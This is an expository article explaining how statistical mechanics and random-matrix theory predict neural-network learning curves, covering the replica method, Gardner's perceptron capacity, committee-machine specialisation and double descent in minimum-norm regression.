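# Learning curves of deep networks: how statistical mechanics and random-matrix theory predict error from depth, width and training-set size

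## What a learning curve is and how physicists calculate one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. A learning curve is a graph of the network's error against the number of training examples, or against the network's width or depth. Engineers usually produce one by training many networks and measuring the error of each, which takes a lot of computation. Since the 1980s, physicists have tried to calculate the curve before any training.

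Physicists start from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives bulk properties of matter, such as pressure, from the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Averages over the molecules in a gas are very predictable, even though nobody can follow every molecule. In a network, the weights correspond to the molecules. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, credits the physicist Elizabeth Gardner with pioneering this approach. Its results describe typical behaviour, whereas older statistical learning theory gives guarantees for the worst case. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that these guarantees have limited practical use because they allow for so many pathological situations.

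### Errors and symbols

A training set holds P examples. Example m is a pair: an input xₘ, which is a list of N0 numbers, and a label yₘ. The network has L hidden layers between input and output, with N units in each. With one hidden layer its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√N0)

where wᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, vᵢ is the weight leading out of it, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Deeper networks repeat the inner step, feeding each layer's units into the next. The ratio α = P/N, the load, measures how much data there is per unit of width. Letters vary from paper to paper, and N is the worst offender: Biehl uses it for the number of inputs.

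The training error is the average squared difference between the label yₘ and the network's output f(xₘ) over the P training examples, (1/P) Σₘ [yₘ − f(xₘ)]². The test error, or generalisation error, is the average of [y − f(x)]² over new examples from the same source. Experimenters estimate it on a finite set of held-out examples. When the labels are categories, the fraction of wrong answers often replaces the squared difference. More data usually lowers the test error, but widening the network does not always do so. In some models the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as width grows, a pattern called double descent.

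### The Gibbs distribution

A training run ends at one particular setting of the weights, which depends on the random starting point and on many details of the algorithm. To get rid of those details, physicists replace the run by a probability distribution over all settings. Write θ for all the weights together and

U(θ) = ½ Σₘ [yₘ − f(xₘ)]²

for the loss. The Gibbs distribution is

p(θ) = ρ(θ) e^(−βU(θ)) / Z, with Z = ∫ ρ(θ) e^(−βU(θ)) dθ.

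Here ρ(θ) is the prior, a distribution that does not depend on the data. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior in which each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ, much as in the usual random initialisation. The number β is 1/T, where T is the temperature. At high temperature the loss has little effect and the distribution is close to the prior. At low temperature nearly all the probability is on weights that fit the training set about as well as any can. The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

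This distribution is also a Bayesian posterior. Suppose each label equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance T. The probability of the P observed labels, given the weights, is then proportional to the product of the factors e^(−[yₘ − f(xₘ)]²/2T), which equals e^(−βU(θ)). By Bayes' rule, multiplying this by the prior and normalising gives the posterior. The temperature is therefore the assumed variance of the label noise. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that the Gaussian prior corresponds to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

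The normalising constant turns out to contain nearly everything of interest. Differentiating log Z with respect to β brings down a factor −U(θ) inside the integral, so that

∂ log Z/∂β = −⟨U⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the Gibbs distribution. The average training error is therefore −(2/P) ∂ log Z/∂β. For the test error, take a new example (x₀, y₀), add the term −s[y₀ − f(x₀)]² to the exponent in Z, differentiate −log Z with respect to s, and set s to zero. What comes out is ⟨[y₀ − f(x₀)]²⟩. It splits into the squared mistake of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction from one sampled network to another, and a theory can get one part right and the other wrong.

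### Quenched and annealed averages

Z still depends on the training set. Some theorists, including Baglioni and colleagues, keep that dependence and calculate the error for one actual training set, such as a particular collection of handwritten digits. Others calculate a curve that holds for any typical training set, which requires averaging log Z over the random choice of examples. Physicists call this the quenched average, a term from the study of disordered magnets, in which the interactions between atoms are random but stay fixed while the atoms' spins change. The annealed average, which is the logarithm of the average of Z, is much easier to compute but can be badly wrong.

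Suppose Z equals 1 with probability 0.99 and a million with probability 0.01. The mean of log Z is 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14. The mean of Z is about 10,001, so the log of the mean is about 9.2. Almost every draw has log Z = 0, so 0.14 is the fairer summary. The annealed figure, 9.2, is almost entirely determined by the one draw in a hundred. Partition functions behave like this because they are exponentials of large numbers. Log Z grows in proportion to the size of the system, and in a large system its value per weight is nearly the same for almost every training set. Ariosto calls this property self-averaging and gives it as the reason for averaging the logarithm.

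The annealed average also has a conceptual fault, because it lets the examples vary together with the weights, as though one could choose the data to suit the network. Ariosto works through a simple case, a single-layer classifier, where the annealed curve disagrees with experiment for this reason. Biehl explains that the annealed average becomes exact at very high temperature T, provided that the number of examples grows in proportion to T to compensate for the weak influence of each one.

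Averaging over training sets requires a rule for generating them, and the usual choice is the teacher-student setting. A network with fixed random weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from those labels. This lets the theorist control how hard the task is and measure success by how closely the student's weights align with the teacher's. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies the matched case, in which the student has the teacher's architecture and its prior is the distribution that produced the teacher's weights. In this case, no method can beat the average prediction of the Gibbs distribution if the temperature matches the label noise, so the calculated learning curve is also a lower bound on the error. The setting is unrealistic for natural images, because their labels do not come from a random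 network and the images are far from independent noise.

### The replica method

For small n, Zⁿ = e^(n log Z) is close to 1 + n log Z. Rearranging and averaging gives the replica identity, with E for the average over training sets:

E log Z = lim (E Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

In the example with the rare million, the right-hand side approaches the true value of 0.138 as n shrinks. It is about 10,000 at n = 1, 0.298 at n = 0.1, 0.148 at n = 0.01 and 0.139 at n = 0.001.

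In that example Zⁿ is easy to average for any n. For a network the average is feasible only when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ is then the partition function of n copies of the network, called replicas, that share the same training set.

1. Average over the training set first, with the weights of all n copies held fixed. The copies had nothing to do with one another before; sharing the random data couples them.
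2. Rewrite the result in terms of a few summary numbers, the order parameters. Typically these are the overlaps between the weights of copy a and copy b, and between each copy and the teacher.
3. Integrate over the order parameters by the saddle-point approximation, explained below.
4. Assume a pattern for the overlaps, work out the answer as a formula in n, and let n go to zero in the formula.

The simplest pattern is replica symmetry, under which every pair of different copies has the same overlap. This assumption can fail even though the copies are identical by construction. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of a disordered magnet, it led to a negative entropy, which is impossible for a quantity that counts states. The physicist Giorgio Parisi corrected the solution by using a pattern in which different pairs can have different overlaps, as *Statistical physics for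 artificial neural networks* (2025) describes.

Step 4 has a second weakness. A function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between. Adding sin(πn), which is zero at every whole number, gives a different limit. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the obvious continuation is typically sufficient. They illustrate this with one Gaussian variable and one random parameter of variance s². With the constants removed, E Zⁿ = 1/√(1 − ns²), and the limit gives the correct answer, s²/2. For whole n, the integral diverges once s² reaches 1/n. At s² = 0.9 it is infinite even for two copies, but the limit still gives the correct value of 0.45, while the annealed answer is 1.15.

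This calculation is not a proof. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the usual checks: whether the saddle point is stable when the copies are allowed to differ, whether the answer respects physical constraints, and whether simulations agree with it. Mathematicians have proved some results first obtained by the replica method, including the solution of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

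### The saddle-point approximation

Suppose Z has the form ∫ e^(−N g(q)) dq, where q is an order parameter and g does not depend on N. When N is large, values of q where g is even slightly above its minimum contribute exponentially less, so the integral depends only on the neighbourhood of q*, the value that minimizes g. To leading order in N, log Z is −N g(q*).

Factorials illustrate how accurate the approximation is. The integral of xᵏe^(−x) from zero to infinity is k!, and expanding around the integrand's peak at x = k gives Stirling's formula, √(2πk)(k/e)ᵏ. The formula is 0.8 per cent too low at k = 10 and 0.08 per cent too low at k = 100.

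In learning problems, g usually has two competing parts, the loss of networks with order parameter q and the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of weight settings that share that q. Networks with low error may be so rare that the Gibbs distribution hardly ever produces them. More data increases the influence of the loss and moves the minimum of g, and a learning curve traces this movement. If a different minimum becomes the deepest, the order parameter and the predicted error both jump, which is a phase transition.

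The approximation requires g to be smooth with a single lowest point, and the number of order parameters must stay small while N grows. The saddle often lies at an imaginary value of some variable, and one must then show that the path of integration can pass through it, which is hard in general. Ringel and colleagues suggest treating the result as a concrete hypothesis to test by experiment.

### Resolvents and deterministic equivalents

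When the output is linear in the trained weights, replicas are unnecessary. Suppose only the last layer learns and φ(x) is the list of N numbers arriving at it. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty κ|v|² on the weights, has the solution

v = (Ĉ + κI)⁻¹ (1/P) Σₘ yₘφ(xₘ), where Ĉ = (1/P) Σₘ φ(xₘ)φ(xₘ)ᵀ.

Ĉ is the covariance matrix measured on the training set. All the randomness of the inputs enters through its resolvent, the matrix (Ĉ + κI)⁻¹. When N and P are comparable, Ĉ is a poor estimate of the true covariance C. For example, if C is the identity and N = P, the eigenvalues of C are all 1, but those of Ĉ range from about 0 to 4.

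Random-matrix theory gets round this with a deterministic equivalent, a fixed matrix that gives nearly the same answer as the random one in any weighted sum of entries that matters for the error. For the resolvent it reads

κ(Ĉ + κI)⁻¹ ≃ κ′(C + κ′I)⁻¹,

so the true covariance replaces the measured one and the penalty changes from κ to κ′. The new penalty solves

κ′ = κ + (κ′/P) Σᵢ tᵢ/(tᵢ + κ′),

where the tᵢ are the N eigenvalues of C. With C equal to the identity, N = P and κ = 0.01, the solution is κ′ = 0.105. Having few examples acts like a penalty ten times stronger than the one the user chose. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) recovers earlier replica results this way in a few lines of algebra.

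Stark and Dörnemann (2026) prove in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* that the error of this replacement shrinks like 1/√P for a single direction and like 1/P for an average over all directions. They also treat products of two resolvents, which appear in the test error because it is quadratic in v, and for which replacing each factor separately gives the wrong answer. Their assumptions on the data are mild, but the inputs must be linear mixtures of independent random numbers. The outputs of a nonlinear layer are not such mixtures, so applying the formula to them requires a further argument that they behave as if they were Gaussian.

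### Three ways to let a network grow

All three tools become accurate only as some quantity goes to infinity, and the answer depends on which quantity. The table shows how much training data each limit corresponds to for a network with one hidden layer and N = N0 = 1,000, or about a million weights. The last column assumes that the output is scaled by 1/√N.

| Limit | Rough number of examples | What the hidden layer does |
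|---|---|---|
| N grows, P fixed | far below 1,000 | stays as random as it began |
| P proportional to N and N0 | around 1,000 | adapts weakly |
| P proportional to N0², N proportional to N0 | around 1,000,000 | can align with a teacher's units |

In the fixed-P limit, the network reduces to regression with the NNGP kernel, a fixed table of similarities between inputs. Ringel and colleagues find that corrections to this picture are small only when P is far below N, which is rarely true of practical networks. The proportional limit includes finite-width effects but still leaves hundreds or thousands of weights per example. The number of examples is comparable to the number of weights only when P is of order N0². Barbier and colleagues argue that large language models are near this regime, because the most compute-efficient training recipes scale parameters and data in equal proportion.

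An actual network, such as one with 1,000 units trained on 3,000 examples, is finite and has a definite error. Each of the three limits gives an approximation to that error, and one of these approximations may be good.

### Standard and mean-field scaling

The factor 1/√N in front of the output is a convention, called standard scaling, that affects how much the hidden layer learns. Before training, the N terms in the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is of order √N and the output is of order 1. If all the terms move in the same direction during training, each needs to change by only 1/√N to change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is a change of 0.01 per term. The individual units change less as N grows, and in the infinite-width limit the hidden layer learns nothing, which is called lazy learning.

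Mean-field scaling uses 1/N instead. The output then starts near zero, and each term has to change by an amount of order 1 to reach a label of order 1, however wide the network. Hidden layers therefore adapt to the data even at infinite width, which is called rich learning. Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the learning rate also needs rescaling under gradient training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that whether learning is lazy or rich depends on how initial weight size, learning rate and width relate to one another. Finite networks can still adapt under standard scaling. Some adaptation remains in the proportional limit, and it comes from fluctuations that would average out at infinite width.

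### Testing a predicted curve

The theory predicts an average over the Gibbs distribution. Monte Carlo sampling tests this prediction with a random walk through weight space that visits each region in proportion to its probability under that distribution. Training networks by gradient descent is a more direct test but a less clean one, because ordinary training does not sample from the Gibbs distribution.

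Langevin sampling is the closest to ordinary training. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss plus weight decay, then adds Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the temperature. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the weights follow the Gibbs distribution. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, follows the equations of motion for a while, and accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH/T)), where ΔH is the change in total energy caused by simulating the motion in discrete time steps. This acceptance rule removes the step-size error of Langevin sampling. Baglioni and colleagues run both methods on networks of 200 units per layer to check one against the other.

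Both methods are slow because every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates the gradient from a small random batch, but using such batches in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo breaks the balance it needs to sample correctly. In *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the batch noise a small, measured part of the total noise. Their sampler handles networks of more than a million weights, and at intermediate temperatures its test error is comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

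That agreement is encouraging, but it is not guaranteed elsewhere. Huang and Deng explain that batch noise differs from thermal noise because its strength varies with direction and with position in weight space. Training can then settle into a steady state in which the weights keep circulating, and their distribution is not a Gibbs distribution at any temperature. Plain gradient descent has no noise, so its end point depends on where it started. Baglioni and colleagues defend the low-temperature Gibbs distribution only as a useful proxy for trained networks. If a formula matches the results of sampling but not those of gradient training, the problem is probably the proxy rather than the mathematics.

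Samplers can also fail, because a random walk may take impractically long to spread through the weights that fit the data. Ringel and colleagues report good evidence, though, that at least the network's outputs settle in reasonable time. Barbier and colleagues start their Hamiltonian sampler close to the teacher's weights, because a training algorithm started elsewhere can get stuck at a worse solution. A run started near the teacher's weights can confirm the lowest error the theory allows, but it takes a separate experiment to test whether any algorithm reaches that error from a random start.

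## The perceptron and the committee machine, 1988 to 1995

The perceptron, the simplest network that learns, has N0 inputs and no hidden layer, and outputs the sign of a weighted sum, sign(w·x). Only the direction of w matters, so theorists either fix its length at |w|² = N0 (the spherical perceptron) or restrict each weight to +1 or −1 (the binary perceptron). Labels are also ±1, and the test error ε is the fraction of new inputs the network misclassifies. Since there are no hidden units, the load here is α = P/N0, the number of examples per weight.

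### Gardner's volume

Gardner asked what fraction of all weight vectors classifies every training example correctly. This fraction is

Z = ∫ ρ(w) Πₘ Θ(yₘ w·xₘ) dw,

where Θ is 1 for a positive argument and 0 otherwise. Physicists call it the Gardner volume. It is the partition function at zero temperature for a loss that counts mistakes.

Her first application was to labels chosen by coin toss, which have no rule to learn, so the perceptron can only memorise them. Each example rules out half of the weight vectors on average, so the average of Z is 2^(−P). Because this average never reaches zero, the annealed calculation cannot show how many labels a spherical perceptron can store. The replica calculation finds this limit using an order parameter q = w¹·w²/N0, the overlap between two randomly chosen solutions. As the solutions become more alike, q approaches 1, and the largest terms in log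 Z per weight are 1/(2(1−q)) from the entropy and −α/(4(1−q)) from the examples. They cancel at α = 2, so the perceptron can store up to two random labels per weight. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) calls this a rather simple case, because the solutions form a single convex region and good algorithms can reach the limit.

Capacity is harder to calculate when the weights are binary. The average number of solutions is 2^(N0−P), which rules out any capacity above α = 1. Yet in the replica-symmetric calculation, the solutions shrink to a point only at α = 4/π, or 1.27, which would mean storing 1.27 bits in each one-bit weight. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain how Krauth and Mézard resolved this contradiction in 1989. The entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions, already reaches zero at α =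 0.833, and the replica-symmetric formula no longer applies beyond that value. At that point two typical solutions still differ in 22 per cent of their weights, so the solutions vanish without first converging. Mathematicians proved the value 0.833 only in 2024.

Memorising random labels and learning a teacher's rule were separate problems in this literature. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines them in one solvable model of a network that learns a rule and memorises exceptions to it.

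### The learning curve of a spherical perceptron

Now let a teacher perceptron with weights w* supply the labels, and let the inputs be independent Gaussian numbers. The order parameter is the overlap R = w·w*/N0, the cosine of the angle between student and teacher. In the plane containing the two vectors, a random input points in a uniformly random direction. Student and teacher disagree about it only if it falls between their two decision boundaries, which happens with probability

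ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student with R = 0 is guessing, and one with R = 1 makes no mistakes.

The calculation of R uses n students that share a training set. Each input x enters only through the sums w*·x/√N0 for the teacher and w·x/√N0 for each student. Over random inputs these sums are jointly Gaussian, with covariances equal to the overlaps. The average of Zⁿ is therefore an integral over the overlaps. The integrand is the volume of student weights with the given overlaps, multiplied by the P-th power of the probability that all n students agree with the teacher on one random input.

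Replica symmetry leaves two numbers, the student-student overlap q and the student-teacher overlap R. They are equal, because the teacher is itself a random weight vector that fits the data, and nothing distinguishes it statistically from any other solution. With n taken to zero, the average of log Z per weight is the stationary value over R of

½ ln(1−R) + R/2 + 2α ∫ Dz H(γz) ln H(γz), with γ = √(R/(1−R)).

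Here Dz denotes an average over a standard Gaussian variable z, and H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x. The first two terms are the entropy. The integral has a simple meaning: H(γz) is the fraction of the surviving students that give a particular answer to a new input, and the whole last term is α times the average logarithm of the fraction that survives one more example. Setting the derivative to zero gives

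R/(1−R) = [α / (π√(1−R²))] ∫ Dz / H(z√(R/(1+R))).

At a load of 1 the solution gives an error of 0.338, and at a load of 4 it gives 0.143. For large α, R approaches 1, the integral approaches 3.20, and ε is close to √(2(1−R))/π. Substituting these gives

ε ≈ 2/(3.20α) = 0.625/α.

An error of 1 per cent thus takes about 62 examples per weight. The curve applies to a student picked at random from those that fit the training examples; other training rules can give a different coefficient. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung derived the 1/P form more generally, for any layered network whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights.

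### Sudden learning with binary weights

If student and teacher both have binary weights, only the entropy changes. The right-hand side of the equation for R stays the same; call its value r. The relation between r and R becomes

R = ∫ Dz tanh(z√r + r).

The point R = 1, r = ∞ is also always a solution, with zero entropy because it represents a single weight vector, the teacher. At small loads the other solution has positive entropy, so exponentially many wrong students fit the data. According to Lucibello and Malatesta, the entropy of the wrong students reaches zero at α = 1.245. The error on new inputs then drops from about 0.26 to exactly zero. A spherical student at the same load still has an error of about 0.31.

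Counting the students closest to the teacher shows why the error does not fall gradually to zero when the weights are binary. For N0 = 10,000, a student that differs from the teacher in a single weight has an overlap of 0.9998 and an error of 0.0064. It should make about 76 mistakes on 12,000 examples, so its chance of fitting them all is around e^(−76), and there are only 10,000 such students. The students closest to the teacher are therefore the first to be eliminated once the load is of order 1. With continuous weights, there is always another student nearer to the teacher, so the error can only shrink steadily.

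Above the jump at α = 1.245, the data identify the teacher, but an algorithm may still fail to find it. The poor solution remains a local maximum of the entropy up to α = 1.492. Between the two thresholds it is metastable, so a random walk that starts among poor students can stay there for a very long time.

### When the annealed approximation works

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, compared the replica results for several perceptrons with two easier theories, the annealed approximation and the high-temperature limit. For a spherical student at zero temperature, the annealed calculation needs only two facts. The volume of weights at overlap R is proportional to (1−R²)^(N0/2), and a student with error ε fits P random examples with probability (1−ε)^P. The predicted R maximises

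½ ln(1−R²) + α ln(1−ε).

Near perfect learning, this is ln ε − αε plus a constant, which is largest at ε = 1/α. The replica formula has the same form there, but with 1.6αε in place of αε.

| At zero temperature | Replica | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical weights, error at α = 1 | 0.338 | 0.354 |
| Spherical weights, error at α = 4 | 0.143 | 0.182 |
| Spherical weights, large α | 0.625/α | 1/α |
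| Binary weights, jump to zero error | α = 1.245 | α = 1.448 |

Biehl works through the high-temperature limit with βα held fixed, where the predicted R minimises βαε − ½ ln(1−R²). The solution is tan(πε) = π/(βα), so ε again decays as 1/(βα) when βα is large.

Seung and colleagues concluded that both theories are very good approximations when the student can realise the rule, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly. The table supports this for the shape of the curve, though a tail coefficient 60 per cent too high is a substantial error. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991) reported similar results for discrete weights in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, where Monte Carlo simulations matched the approximate theories quantitatively at high temperature but only qualitatively at low temperature.

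Lyuu and Rivin proved the annealed threshold of α = 1.448 rigorously in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. They showed that the expected number of wrong binary perceptrons that fit the data grows exponentially with N0 up to this threshold and vanishes above it. An earlier proof by Baum and Lyuu, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, established perfect generalization only above α = 2.08. Between 1.245 and 1.448, almost every training set leaves no wrong perceptron, and the expected number is large only because rare training sets leave an enormous number.

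Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned this kind of counting into a general upper bound. They group the possible students by error, multiply the number at each error ε by (1−ε)^P, the probability that such a student fits all P training examples, and add up the results above some error level. If the sum is tiny, no student with error above that level is likely to fit all the examples. The bound can reproduce sudden drops in error that older worst-case theory does not predict. It requires a finite set of students, because the sum counts each student separately, even when nearly identical weight vectors fit or fail the examples together. With continuous weights, there are infinitely many such vectors and the sum is infinite.

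### Rules that the student cannot realise

For unrealisable rules, Seung and colleagues found that both approximations generally get the shape of the curve wrong. The annealed average lets the examples adjust to the student, and the amount of adjustment depends on how many mistakes remain. Suppose the best possible student errs on 10 per cent of inputs, and the loss counts mistakes at inverse temperature β = 2. The annealed average gives each example that this student gets wrong a weight of e^(−2), or 0.135, relative to one that it gets right. The predicted training error is then

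0.1 × 0.135 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135) = 0.015,

whereas on a large real training set the student would make mistakes on about 10 per cent of the examples. With a realisable rule this distortion fades as the student approaches the teacher, because there are fewer and fewer mistakes to discount. With an unrealisable rule it remains however many examples there are.

Replica theory predicts two further effects for such rules. The first is that lowering the temperature makes the student fit its training set more closely but does not always reduce the test error. Some of the remaining training mistakes are accidents of the particular sample, and a student at low temperature adjusts its weights to remove them. A student at moderate temperature can therefore generalise better. The second effect is a spin-glass phase, named after magnets with conflicting interactions. No student satisfies all the examples,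 and different students satisfy different subsets. The result is many almost equally good minima separated by high barriers, and replica symmetry can fail.

Seung and colleagues had solved only single-layer networks, and they assumed that their conclusions about realisable rules would also hold for networks with hidden layers. The committee machine provided a test of this assumption.

### The committee machine

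A committee machine has one hidden layer of N perceptrons, and its output is their majority vote, sign(Σᵢ sign(wᵢ·x)). Training changes only the weights into the hidden units. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, Schwarze and Hertz studied a student committee learning from a teacher of the same architecture, in the limit where N is large but still far smaller than the input dimension N0.

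They began with a tree-shaped version, in which each of the N hidden units sees its own group of N0/N inputs, for N0 weights in total. Their replica calculation gives ε = arccos(f)/π with f = (2/π) arcsin R. For continuous weights the error falls smoothly, with a tail of 1.25/α, twice that of the perceptron. It doubles because, near R = 1, ε is proportional to the fourth root of 1−R instead of the square root. The entropy ½ ln(1−R) is then 2 ln ε instead of ln ε, which moves the maximum to twice the error. For binary weights the error again jumps. At temperature 1 the jump is at α = 1.98, and poor students remain metastable up to α = 3.56. In simulations with 9 hidden units and 75 inputs, the error followed different paths as the training set grew and then shrank, as expected near such a jump.

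Full connections change the behaviour, because each hidden unit now sees every input and any two units can swap roles without changing the output. With P of order N0, every student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit. This is the symmetric phase. The student units share a weak common direction, which is enough to decide the vote, and the whole committee acts like one perceptron. The best direction for it is the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. A teacher unit's sign has a correlation of √(2/π) with its weighted sum, and the error of this single perceptron is

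ε₀ = arccos(√(2/π))/π = 0.206.

More data of the same order cannot lower the error below this plateau. When the number of examples, P, is of order N·N0, the number of weights, specialisation becomes possible: each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit, and the error drops discontinuously. It drops to zero if the weights are binary, while for continuous weights the drop is followed by a decay in proportion to N·N0/P. A committee with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units would get close to the plateau after some thousands of examples but would need on the order of 100,000 to leave it. Müller and colleagues, whose simulations are described below, summarise the error as scaling first as inputs/examples and then as (inputs × hidden units)/examples, where the first law describes the approach to the plateau rather than to zero.

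These results for full connections came from the annealed approximation. Schwarze and Hertz repeated the calculation with replicas in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*. They again found the plateau and the jump, but the locations of the transitions changed considerably. They also found that the height of the plateau depends on temperature, with more noise giving a lower error, which the annealed theory had not shown. This resembles the unrealisable perceptron, probably for the same reason, since a symmetric committee cannot reproduce its teacher and has many spare weights that can fit accidents of the sample. The assumption of Seung and colleagues was therefore correct for the main features of the curve but not for its numerical values.

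The symmetric state remains metastable however large the training set, and the time a random walk needs to leave it grows exponentially with network size. Schwarze and Hertz saw this in Monte Carlo runs on binary committees with 5 and 15 hidden units and 99 inputs. At low temperature the runs stayed on the plateau past the predicted transition, and only warmer runs followed the prediction. On the plateau, the test error agreed well with theory but the training error did not, which they took as a sign that replica symmetry fails there.

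They also used backpropagation, which does not sample from the Gibbs distribution, to train a version with 45 inputs and 3 hidden units with smooth responses. Averaged over 50 runs, the error levelled off and then declined smoothly to zero. The decline was smooth because the average combined runs that had specialised with runs that were stuck. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) extended the theory to general activation functions and again found that specialisation occurs at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights.

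### The simulations of Müller and colleagues

In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995), Müller, Finke and colleagues looked for the same transition in ordinary small networks with up to 256 parameters and 32,768 training examples. Their main network had 8 inputs, 8 sigmoid hidden units and 4 outputs that gave class probabilities, for a total of 108 parameters including biases. A random teacher network of the same shape generated each training label by sampling from its output probabilities. The team trained student networks by conjugate gradient descent, a faster variant of gradient descent, and averaged the results over 128 to 512 training sets for a single teacher.

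They measured error by the average negative log-probability that the student gave to the correct class. For this measure a classical statistical argument predicts

error = H₀ + m/(2P)

at large P, where H₀ is the unavoidable part due to random labels and m is the number of parameters. A plot of error against 1/P should then be a straight line with slope m/2, which is 54 for this network.

With few examples the plot was straight, but its slope was 24, the value expected for a network with only 48 parameters. A classifier with 8 inputs, 4 outputs and no hidden layer would have 36, so the small-sample slope is closer to a linear network's than to the full network's. Near 400 examples the error began to fall faster than 1/P. From about 500 to 3,000 examples, a correction proportional to 1/P² fitted the difference from the predicted line. Above 3,000 the predicted tail appeared, with a fitted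 slope of 57. For a larger network, with 16 inputs and 10 hidden units, parameter counting gives a slope of 106. The measured slope was 104, but only above 5,000 examples.

Müller and colleagues attribute the break to specialisation. To check this, they paired student units with teacher units in the order that made their weights overlap most. The overlap rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000, more gradually than the break in the error would suggest. Choosing the best of 40,320 possible orders produces some overlap even between unrelated networks, so 0.35 may mean very little, but 0.9 is unlikely to arise by chance. Eight hidden units are too few to tell a true discontinuity from a rapid but smooth change.

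Most of the runs started from the teacher's own weights, which could have made learning look too easy. In the small-sample range, random starts gave the same error, so even students that started from the teacher's weights drifted to a symmetric solution. With many examples, random starts ended in slightly worse minima but gave almost the same slope, 56. Müller and colleagues expected most practical training sets to fall in the range of the break and the faster decay, where model-selection methods that assume a smooth learning curve are likely to perform poorly.

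## One frozen random layer and the double-descent curve

The committee machine is hard to analyse because training changes its hidden weights. If the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights, random-matrix theory can replace the replica method. The learning curve then has a peak, which appears even in linear regression on the raw inputs.

### Linear regression without a penalty

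Let each input x have N0 independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and let its label be w*·x plus noise of variance Δ. The signal S = |w*|² is the variance of the noiseless label. Minimum-norm regression picks the w with the smallest squared training error, or the shortest such w if there are several. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent from zero weights ends at this solution, because each step adds a combination of training inputs, so w stays in their span.

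The excess test error is the average of [w*·x − w·x]² over new inputs, so it leaves out the noise in the new label itself. Part of it comes from directions the training set does not cover. If P is below N0, the inputs span only P of the N0 directions, and w misses a fraction 1 − P/N0 of the signal. The rest comes from label noise and equals

(Δ/P) Σ 1/λ,

where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues λ of the measured covariance matrix Ĉ. A small λ marks a direction in which the training inputs hardly vary. To fit a little noise along it, the regression needs a large weight, which then does damage on new inputs.

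The Marchenko-Pastur law describes these eigenvalues when N0 and P are both large. With γ = N0/P, their density is

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ) between λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)².

If γ is above 1, a further fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For γ below 1 the average of 1/λ is 1/(1 − γ). For γ above 1, the nonzero eigenvalues follow the same law with N0 and P exchanged, up to a change of scale. Inserting these averages gives the excess error:

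- Δ N0/(P − N0) when P exceeds N0;
- S(1 − P/N0) + Δ P/(N0 − P) when P is below N0.

The table shows the results for N0 = 100, S = 1 and Δ = 0.25. The last column relates to the ridge penalty discussed below.

| P | Smallest nonzero λ | Missed signal | Noise | Excess error | With the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
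| 110 | 0.002 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, so regression with 90 or 110 examples does worse than that model. Going from 50 examples to 133 doesn't reduce the error. The error peaks at P = N0, where the lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero. With fewer examples than inputs, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the shortest has a moderate length. With many more examples than inputs, the noise averages out. At P = N0, exactly one weight vector fits the data, including the noise, and it is usually very long.

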